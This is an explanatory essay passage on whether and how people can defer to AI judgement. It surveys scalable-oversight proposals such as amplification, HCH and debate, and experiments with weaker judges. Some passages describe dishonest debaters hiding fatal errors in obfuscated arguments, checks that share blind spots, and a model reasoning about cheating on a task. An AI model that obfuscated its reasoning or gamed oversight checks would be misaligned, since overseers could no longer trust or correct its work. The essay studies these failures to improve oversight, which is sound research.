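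If an AI needs to learn as efficiently as an expert before people can rely on it for such questions, it may soon surpass experts. An AI that learned as much from one outage as the engineer does could study the records of a million outages. By the time the company could trust it with the ten-year decision, it might be far better than any engineer in every field with plentiful records. Developers would then lose the advantages of deferring to a fairly weak AI.

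Redwood tentatively thinks that AIs will not need to learn this efficiently, because they can use more data and have other advantages, such as speed and numbers. It isn't confident, and says the possibility that they will need to makes deference look substantially less attractive. More data cannot make up for slow learning in fields that have little data, where efficient learning matters most. More reassuringly, efficient learning may take so much computing power that an AI could do it only for a few important questions. Otherwise Redwood offers no solution, and concludes that developers would need to be more careful and would probably have to slow down.

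### Whether a good philosopher would stay aligned

Some researchers fear that alignment and good philosophical judgement could conflict. An AI that does alignment research needs to understand what values are, but philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, so a competent researcher should be unsure. If there are such facts, doing what people want might sometimes be wrong, because people sometimes want things that morality forbids. An AI that follows this argument can't be certain that it ought to serve people.

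On this view, training an AI to be loyal may also train it to be a bad philosopher. It might come to deny that there are moral facts, because denying them never interferes with loyalty. It might express doubt about ethics in general but never about its own values, which would distort its thinking about the values of AIs. Or it might learn to hide its doubts. Similarly, an AI that accepts correction from people who understand ethics or strategy less well than it does would have to accept some corrections that it has good reason to think mistaken.

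One proposed solution is to divide the work among AI systems. Some would study philosophy without acting on it, others would plan on behalf of people or institutions, and the rest would be tools that follow instructions and don't need philosophy. This would keep philosophical doubts from influencing the systems that act. But someone must decide which philosophical conclusions the planning systems should use, and if people cannot check those conclusions, they are still deferring to the systems that reached them.

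A better answer is that doubt need not lead to resistance. A civil servant can be unsure whether a policy is just and still carry it out, or refuse without sabotaging the department. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, described such an AI in a talk he gave in a personal capacity in December 2025. It would act as a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. Redwood would also leave long-run decisions about values, such as how people should govern the Earth, to people, so the AIs would have fewer moral questions to answer. The answer works only if training can produce an AI that stays willing to accept correction even when it has doubts. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to base that willingness on the doubts, because an AI may resolve them in a way people dislike. The off-switch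 results support him, since in those games a more certain AI had less reason to defer.

Commercial pressure could also distort an AI's judgement. An AI that understood the situation well might tell a company's staff that the company was being reckless. Redwood notes that this would give the company a reason to train the opinion out, or to avoid building AIs that reason well about such matters. A company could also ignore good advice to slow down, and so lose much of the benefit of a wise adviser.

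### How human-like an AI has to be

Carlsmith's talk dealt with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book, current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. The things these AIs want most would be worthless to people, and superintelligent AIs would be able to get them.

Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are plausible but not certain. AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing, so human concepts such as goodness are available to shape their motives, and it has not been very hard to turn them into reasonable assistants. On the other hand, he showed his audience the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that was considering whether to cheat on a task. The model kept repeating nonsense about "illusions" between more or less sensible sentences.

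Carlsmith does not think disaster follows even if an AI's drives are strange. An AI would need exactly the right values if people were going to let it rule the world, but few people would trust anyone with that job, human or not. An assistant that follows instructions safely can have odd values, as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He compares this to software that sorts pictures. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. This shows that the software behaves strangely on some inputs, but not that such inputs will turn up in use or that the mistakes would be catastrophic. He knows of no good argument that slightly wrong values would make an AI resist correction.

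This is a good reply about motives, but it is less reassuring about judgement. People can find and count the software's mistakes because everyone can see that the picture shows a gorilla, but nobody knows the right answer about the ten-year design. If an AI reasons about the design in a way that no engineer would, the engineers can't tell whether it understands the problem better than they do or is making a mistake like taking a gorilla for a school bus.

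Human-like reasoning is useful in an AI trusted with decisions because people have long experience of how human experts go wrong. A manager who interviews a candidate has met hundreds of other people and has some idea of what a good interview predicts. Redwood warns that people have much less experience of how AIs vary, so a trial that works well for people may reveal less about an AI. But Redwood hopes to train AIs to avoid human faults such as believing what suits them, and also to look for new biases that training may have created. It also considers the possibility that AIs use concepts so different from people's that they fail to learn what people mean by, say, accepting correction. It thinks strong versions of this worry are unlikely to be true, but admits that it has no great proposals for dealing with them.

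A broader objection is that current AIs do not judge anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models continue patterns of text and have no beliefs about the world. They compare human and machine judgement at seven stages and find a basic difference at each. For example, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" notices the speaker's voice and face, but a model that gets only the words may miss the threat. They think bigger models become more fluent without gaining better access to the truth, and they worry that people will mistake a plausible answer for one that somebody has checked.

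That last worry is serious for hard-to-check work, where people may only be able to tell whether an answer is plausible. The larger claim matters less to whether anyone should defer to an AI. An engineer who relies on an AI's advice needs it to be right more often than she is, and a system might achieve this whether or not it has beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accept that outside mechanisms can tie a model's answers to the facts. Training on tasks with checkable answers is plausibly one such mechanism, but a ten-year design has no checked answers to train on.

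### How well current AIs judge

The available evidence suggests that AIs are much better at work with a clear score than at work without one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws and making programs run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, acting stealthily and anticipating what an opponent would do.

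Weak strategic judgement is a reason not to defer to these agents, but it also makes them less dangerous, since an AI would need the same skill to plan against people. Improving an AI's judgement so that it gives better advice could therefore also make it more able to scheme against people. The findings apply to models that companies were using in early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

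A more recent test directly measures reasoning that nobody can check against facts. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests into a single score from 0 (random guessing) to 100. Most of the team works at Redwood Research and the rest at Anthropic.

In LMCA, the largest test, models judge arguments instead of answering philosophical questions, because experts disagree about the answers. Cooper and colleagues collected 560 short texts that each take a position on a subject such as philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated every argument using detailed criteria, and models then rated the same arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the score as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts'.

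The second test measures consistency. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the company's new design will last ten years, and a 40% chance that it will last ten years and save money. These answers cannot both be right, because the second outcome includes the first. The index uses 567 checks of this general kind, and the researchers approved each one by hand. A model can pass them all and still be wrong, but people have little reason to trust a model that keeps contradicting itself.

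The third test has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They concern unusual situations an AI might face, such as dealing with a near-copy of itself or with someone who can predict exactly what it will do. The index excludes another 130 questions about a model's own attitudes in decision theory.

On 10 August 2026 the highest score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6, give or take 2.1. No model is likely to reach 100, because human ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that ideal ratings would earn about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index. The other two tests make up 20% each and have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the index is

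0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores differ widely across the tests that make up the average. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the best scores for judging arguments and for consistency were well below their ceilings. Overall scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year if the trend continues.

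Their results somewhat support the view that models judge arguments less well than experts. When two or more people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. For about fifty arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model's score depends heavily on how often it agrees with her. If she and her colleagues share a mistaken view of what makes an argument good, a model that rated arguments correctly would lose points. The consistency test does not have this weakness because it compares a model only with itself.

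The index also tests only a small part of what Redwood asks for. Rating someone else's short argument takes minutes, while an AI in charge of safety research would have to come up with the considerations itself and act on them for months. To test whether a model can come up with considerations, the researchers have it write a new argument against a position. A second model then rates the argument after seeing how experts rated earlier ones. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but they have not yet added this test to the index.

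### Testing judgement that nobody can grade

Redwood suggests ways to test AIs on longer and harder work. Researchers could choose a field that people have already explored thoroughly, such as string theory, train an AI without the later discoveries, and see how much progress it makes on its own. Josh Clymer's essay similarly proposes that developers leave out all data from after 2020, then check whether the AI forecasts better than people and finds the main results of recent research. Redwood also suggests asking AIs to reproduce or improve on unpublished research from a few safety organisations, since the models could not have read the answers.

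Forecasting could serve as a test of judgement as well as a skill to train. If developers never train an AI to forecast and then give it large resources and hard questions, it has to work out for itself how to gather evidence, whom or what to consult and how far to trust each source. People can score its forecasts once the events have happened. If developers train the AI on forecasting directly, a good score may show only that it has learned to forecast.

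When people have to grade an AI's work themselves, the AI may learn to match their opinions rather than the truth. Redwood proposes testing for this by deliberately making the grading worse. Developers would train one AI with careful graders and another with hasty ones, then have the best available experts assess both. If the second AI does almost as well as the first, its judgement does not depend much on the quality of its graders, which gives some hope that it would stay sound on questions that even the best experts cannot grade. If the second AI does much worse, the first has probably picked up its own graders' errors too.

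Clymer also hopes to recognise good judgement in conversation. He imagines an AI explaining why he is wrong about something, seeing at once that it is right, and then hearing that it has twenty more items on its list. This would be impressive, but a very persuasive AI without good judgement could have the same conversation with him.

A long trial would be better evidence. If developers planned to let AIs work alone for five months at fifty times human speed, they could first run a one-month trial, in which each AI would do about four years' worth of human work. But people might need many months or even years to assess the result, because in messy conceptual work, checking an answer can take nearly as long as producing it. Redwood suggests finding ways to help people review such work faster, though it doubts that the gain would be large in every field that matters.

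## Whether people aided by AI could follow any reasoning

People may need months to review an AI's work on hard questions, so several proposals give the reviewers AI helpers. With this help, people would check one small piece at a time and build up a verdict on the whole. The plan fails if some reasoning works but people can't follow it, no matter how many of them share the task.

### Splitting a question among many helpers

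Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting her split a question among many copies of people or AIs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an encryption library ever reuses a secret key. She can't read the whole library, but she can ask which routines create keys, which requests reach those routines, and whether two requests in a certain order would get the same key. Copies of an AI assistant answer these subquestions, and she combines their answers.

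Developers then train the assistant on her question and her final answer (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). Because her time is scarce, they also train models to split the questions and combine the answers for her. In the next round the improved assistant answers the subquestions, so she can take on harder questions. If every answer draws on three others and training loses nothing, ten rounds would imitate a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions at the bottom.

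HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of this tree, made up entirely of people. The engineer asks other people her subquestions, and they can ask others further subquestions. Suppose the library has 300,000 lines, and each person has time to compare two passages of 300 lines. There are 1,000 passages, which make 499,500 pairs. If everyone consults ten others, the tree has a million people six levels down, enough to compare every pair. One of them notices that two routines take keys from the same counter. People who each read only ten short answers pass this finding up the tree, and the engineer learns that the library can reuse a key.

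Comparing every combination of passages soon becomes impractical. Finding a flaw that shows up only when someone reads three passages together would take 166 million comparisons. HCH can use fewer if someone near the top asks which passages handle keys, so its power depends on people finding good ways to divide a question.

### Letting two AIs argue

In debate, an opponent looks for the weak point in each AI's argument, so the person doesn't have to think of the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the traveller's mind. The traveller then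 decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and only that AI wins.

The traveller doesn't hear every argument about beaches, prices and weather. But if both AIs argue as well as possible, each reply is the best one available, so the one line of argument the traveller hears is evidence about all the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner can't judge a champion's move but can count the score after another champion has tried to beat it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable pieces, because a debate also narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

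All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. Amplification depends on a similar assumption about the person who asks the subquestions, though developers could weaken that assumption by training an AI to ask questions that expose inconsistent answers.

### Perfect search and practical help

Christiano hoped that one of these procedures would be universal, so that its answers would dominate any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to a computation C of limited size. He separated the idealised form of each procedure from a practical one. In an idealised debate, both sides play perfectly. Max-HCH, a variant of HCH, likewise relies on perfect optimisation, which always finds the best available option. Christiano also considered giving HCH a perfect search for advice. The search goes through every possible note about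 as long as a description of C, picks the one that HCH rates most informative, and gives it to HCH before HCH answers. For the encryption library, the best note might name the two passages that share a counter, so that HCH would need one comparison instead of 499,500.

The search finds whatever HCH rates most highly, which could be a persuasive mistake. It also requires far more computation than any real computer could do. The practical form uses C's own computation as a hint. Suppose C has learned, as in the earlier example, to link backdoors with an odd way of naming variables. Debaters who trained alongside C and share its weights may have learned the same link and could point the judge to the training examples that support it. People could also use tools for reading a network's internal workings.

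Christiano has described a simple setup where one network has two outputs, one for planning and one for answering the supervisor's questions. Both learn from the same data. He worries about the case where the planning output relies on something that the answering output doesn't use in its answers.

He did not expect a practical version to be universal unless the idealised one was. In *Towards formalizing universality* he judged that none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without a further mechanism. He worked on the idealised question first, to find out what universality requires before dealing with the limits of real algorithms.

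### Deduction from learned axioms

Christiano returned to the kind of C that searches for a program that has answered old questions well, then uses it on new ones, to see what a universal overseer would have to do.

The easiest case is a program that reasons by deduction from axioms it has learned, for example that a certain poker player's eyes twitch more when he lies. An overseer who can see the old questions can follow the deductions, check how well the axioms explain the known answers, and raise her confidence in the axioms accordingly. She can then apply them to new questions and reach the same conclusions as the program.

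Suppose the overseer first gives an axiom a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If it is true, each of twenty past results had a 90% chance of turning out as it did, and if it is false, a 50% chance. Together the results multiply the odds that the axiom is true by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, which takes its probability above 99%. But this final probability depends on the one she started with. If C tried a million worthless rules, about one would match all twenty results by luck. If she starts at one in a million, the same results raise the axiom's probability to only about 11%. So she needs to know how C searched as well as what it found.

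The method also assumes that people can understand the axioms. If the program's axioms use unfamiliar concepts, the overseer has to translate them first.

### A physical simulation

Translation is the main difficulty when the program answers questions by simulating physics. The overseer can check its laws of motion the same way she checks the axioms, by seeing how well they account for past results. But if the program simulates two people in a room atom by atom, she also has to extract any beliefs about the people from a list of atomic positions.

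Christiano would have the overseer search for a "bridging" hypothesis, a rule that connects the atoms to facts people recognise. One rule might identify a cluster of atoms as a woman's hand. If the rule is right, the cluster should close around the cup whenever the records show the woman picking it up. A rule that explains many such facts is probably correct, and the overseer can then use it to learn facts that no record contains.

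She still has to find the rule. Christiano hopes this will not be much harder than C's original search for the physics, because a simulation that answers everyday questions must already encode part of the connection between atoms and everyday things. He gives no proof, and the connection might be scattered through the program in a form that is hard to find even though it is easy to run.

### Reasoning by an unfamiliar method

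Christiano then describes a method that resembles no human way of thinking. In simplified form, the program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for a yes-or-no statement, and the number where they meet is supposed to be the chance that both statements are true. The table must obey certain rules. For example, if one statement is certain to be true, the chance that it and a second statement are both true must equal the chance of the second alone. Of all the tables that obey the rules, the program picks the one that scores highest on a mathematical formula and takes the forecast from one corner.

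If the forecasts are good, the rest of the table probably contains accurate beliefs too, perhaps about oil prices or a coming strike, but the rows have no labels. Even twenty rows can be matched to twenty known statements in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on having an argument for why the method works, though one would help. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the method, and a version people could follow might be far longer than the program. Some methods that work may have no such argument. So she must base her trust in the table on its record.

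He suggests that she compare two explanations of that record. The first is that the program happens to obey rules that make sense under a particular labelling and also happens to forecast well. The second is that the labelling is right and the world tends to resemble the tables that score highest. The second explains both facts together, so a careful reasoner might find it simpler and come to believe the whole table.

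This is the weakest step in the argument. It works only if the simpler explanation is true in exactly the cases where people would believe the table after full reflection. Christiano hoped this condition held but called the discussion speculative, and he knew of no formal account of such reasoning that even applied here.

### A process that designs another process

People sometimes trust a method with little testing because they understand why it should work. A mathematician can trust a program that searches for proofs if a reliable checker approves each one. Similarly, an AI might design a new way of reasoning and adopt it before the method has any track record to examine.

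Suppose a process f designs a process g. People trust g because they trust f and f has good reasons to trust g. An overseer who dominates f knows those reasons, so she can start from them to try to understand g. If g then designs something else, she can repeat the step, starting from what she has learned about g.

Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque methods that "just work". But the step assumes that the overseer has already dealt with f, which may use unlabelled tables too. It also assumes that the method that made her universal still works once she has absorbed all the knowledge in f. He thought it probably would, unless the method depended closely on what she knew at the start.

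### Using HCH to check itself

Even if HCH could follow any reasoning, its own answers might be unsafe. The enormous number of people in its tree would pass countless ideas to one another. Some ideas might spread because they are persuasive rather than true, and a plan that works against the tree's purpose could develop without anyone intending it.

Christiano's proposed remedy is filtered HCH, which checks its own computations before it releases an answer. It first answers the question with help from smaller copies of itself. A filter then reviews the record of that work, using filtered HCH to find the best argument that something went wrong, and checks whether that argument is good enough to reject the work. The filter does this three times. If at least two of the three checks find a problem, filtered HCH returns an error symbol instead of the answer.

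The filter should succeed if filtered HCH is universal with respect to smaller computations, because a plan to corrupt the tree must contain some account of why it would work, and a universal checker would also know that account.

Suppose a computation of a given size goes bad with probability ε, and each of three checks needs k times as much computation. Each check then goes bad with probability about kε. The majority is wrong only if at least two checks go bad, which has a probability of about 3k²ε², because there are three ways to pick the two. With ε = 0.001 and k = 10, each check goes bad about 1 time in 100 and the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a computation without the filter.

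The gain disappears if the checks are too unreliable. With ε = 0.01 and the same k, each check fails 1 time in 10, and two or more fail 2.8% of the time, which is worse than the 1% without a filter.

The estimate also assumes that the checks fail independently of one another and of the question. If all three have the same blind spot, they fail together, and in the first example the failure rate stays at 1 in 100, ten times as high as with no filter. Some questions might corrupt nearly every computation that processes them, in which case repeating the check would barely help. An opponent trying to defeat the filter would look for such questions.

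### What a limited judge can decide

Debate has the firmest theory. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer only questions that can be solved in that much time. If one AI proposes answers for it to check, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Debate extends its reach further, to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in this class, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a perfectly played debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

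Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512 and how many are above. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half and gives a count for each half, and they repeat the process. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. About a thousand halvings would be enough for all numbers of up to 300 digits, which nobody could test one by one.

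People have to read the debates, and their time is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how little a judge needs to read. In its method, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step, and the two values it depends on. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), 20 of which identify the step. The paper proves that judges who read this little can still decide essentially everything that debate can decide.

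The count leaves out the effort of understanding the dispute. In a formal computation, each step is a simple operation on two values. But if the company debates its ten-year design, the disputed step might be whether customers will still want monthly invoices in 2034, which the judge can't look up.

Irving and colleagues present the link to complexity theory as an analogy, and the worries they list show how much it leaves out. The theory assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, but people tend to accept bad arguments for what they already believe. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, a person may have to approve a single inference full of words she doesn't know. She can do that if the inference has a simple logical form. But some sound reasoning might depend on methods people haven't discovered yet, and a debater might be unable to convince her that such a method is valid.

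Randomness can also make a misleading argument hard to refute. Suppose Alice simulates a year of payments traffic to show that a design will cope. If she takes each month's traffic from the most favourable tenth of possible outcomes, no single month looks impossible, but the chance of a year that good is one in a trillion if the months are independent. Bob can't refute her by pointing to one false step. He may be able to show that the whole year is implausible, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists.

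### An error that nobody can find

These theorems also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds any false step. *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people with ordinary abilities before human judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments and thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification.

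*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, though it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but can't tell which. If he picks a range, she splits it again.

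Bob could guess, but with three rounds, ten claims in each round and one false claim at the bottom, he would find the false claim only once in 1,000 debates. He could also tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but he could say that about any long argument, so a judge who always believed him would reject sound arguments too. Amplification has the same problem when an engineer gets ten plausible answers, one of them wrong, and combines them into a false conclusion.

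One solution is to make Alice write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the debater with the right answer can expect to do better under its rules, even with limited computing time. The later paper on prover-estimator debate explains that this approach requires the debaters to give the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a new encryption library, Alice would need to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection beforehand.

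### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

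Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, but he can still give the overall claim a 0% chance because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice can't find the false subclaim either, so whichever one she picks is probably true, and Bob's figure for it is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so she can't gain much from the flaw.

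An honest Alice who knows that all ten subclaims are true is in a better position. If Bob wrongly doubts her, she can trace his largest error down through the subclaims until he contradicts his earlier estimate or the person judges the dispute. The rewards grow each round, so catching him late makes up for her earlier losses.

In software review, the rules would push Alice to provide good tests. Bob might doubt any single test, but enough of them could show that the code probably works. If she writes code so tangled that neither of them can tell where it fails, he can give her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show he is wrong.

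Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain reward, and that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below that level without using vastly more computation than she does. The guarantee for the honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

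For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Fifty of the 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each study had a 1% chance of error, the chance of losing the majority would be at most 4%, even if the errors fell in the worst possible pattern, so ρ is 4. A proof with 300 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. A 1% chance of error in each step could make failure certain, and ρ is 300.

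A value of ρ equal to the number of subclaims always works, but the rules then offer little advantage over guessing. With ten subclaims, three rounds and a ρ of 4, developers would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful training signal, compared with 1,000 if Bob guessed. If an honest argument is less stable than the rules allow for, Alice may lose even though her answer is right. People then miss a true conclusion but are not led to accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could write mathematical arguments as proofs for a computer to check, and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

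An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, now among the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected result.

The computation Bob's strategy requires also rises steeply with the number of subclaims, q. It includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to proceed in very small steps. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. To make this more likely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

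In an online discussion of the protocol, one commenter doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. Another asked whether the worry was that a Bob who exists only in theory is of little practical use, which seems the strongest ground for doubt. This second participant thought debate's practical value would depend on how much it costs to train AIs this way and how much more reliable they become.

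The condition that Alice can answer every subclaim raises the same difficulty as the unlabelled table. An AI may have learned from millions of examples that a library probably has a backdoor, but be unable to break that belief into claims it can defend one by one. Prover-estimator debate makes it harder for such an AI to win with a false argument, but gives it no way to put what it has learned into words.

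## What happens when weaker judges supervise stronger AIs

Researchers have proved theorems about debate, and they have also held debates with models and people to see how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be and still pick the right answer. To score the judge, they need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They either hide information from the judge or choose a judge who is less able than the debaters.

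Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many of these experiments, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has the same structure, since a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Engineers who ask one AI whether an encryption library is safe are in this position.

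### When only the debaters have read the text

Many early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. Only the debaters could read the text, so the judge depended on what they revealed. The results improved over time, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Parrish et al. (2022) found that short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael et al. (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Khan et al. (2024) got good results from debates between language models, and their judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

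Judges in these experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. Michael et al. examined the human judges' mistakes and found that many came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that a consultant would leave out.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win such debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said his team repeated the comparison with consultancy because the AI judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultancy may have done badly in that study only because the judge was gullible. His team trained a better-calibrated judge, whose confidence more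 closely matched how often it was right, and still found that only debate improved as the debaters grew stronger.

Debate helps less when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that part of its advantage came from finding evidence rather than understanding it better. Quotations from the hidden text can give the judge the missing evidence, as with the month-end invoices, but no quotation would reveal the flaw in the encryption library to the engineers.

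Kenton et al. (2024) therefore tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, with weak AI judges and stronger debaters. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the reading experiments. Later work has mostly confirmed that debate is less reliable in this setting, but has also found cases where it clearly helps.

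### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the full problem and a stronger model's proposed solution. In their debates, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. In their version of consultancy, the stronger model defends its own solution without a critic. Neither the critic nor the stronger model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in the reading experiments.

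The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored each judge's verdicts in a way that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The last column shows how many points debate added to this score, compared with consultancy:

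| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

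The two smallest figures could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The gap in solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain the pattern. A critic helped Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight, as much as it helped a judge that could solve puzzles nearly as well as the debater.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence. These judges checked solutions much less often once a critic was present, so adding a critic can make a weak judge less careful.

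In the three successful pairs, the judge improved mainly by approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because a wrong approval rewards flawed work, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

With only five pairs, it is hard to say which condition matters more, or whether both are just signs of a more capable judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extended the result to mathematics and described it in terms of a minimum level of ability the judge needs. They also found that a single critique worked about as well as a debate with rebuttals. In theory, debate works because many rounds narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, so these experiments offer little evidence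 about that part of the theory.

### People who start with the wrong answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online to judge questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers. The debaters knew far more about the subjects than the judges did, though they had no text that the judges couldn't see.

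The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to give the wrong answer to a question about American policy on them. Judges chose an answer, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

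The debate judges started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing between the two answers would have been wrong half the time. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but an overseer this unreliable could not be the only check on an encryption library.

Verdicts were more reliable when they came from confident people or combined several people's votes. People who read the debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, were right about 61% of the time overall. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, a little over a quarter of the total, were right 75% of the time. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

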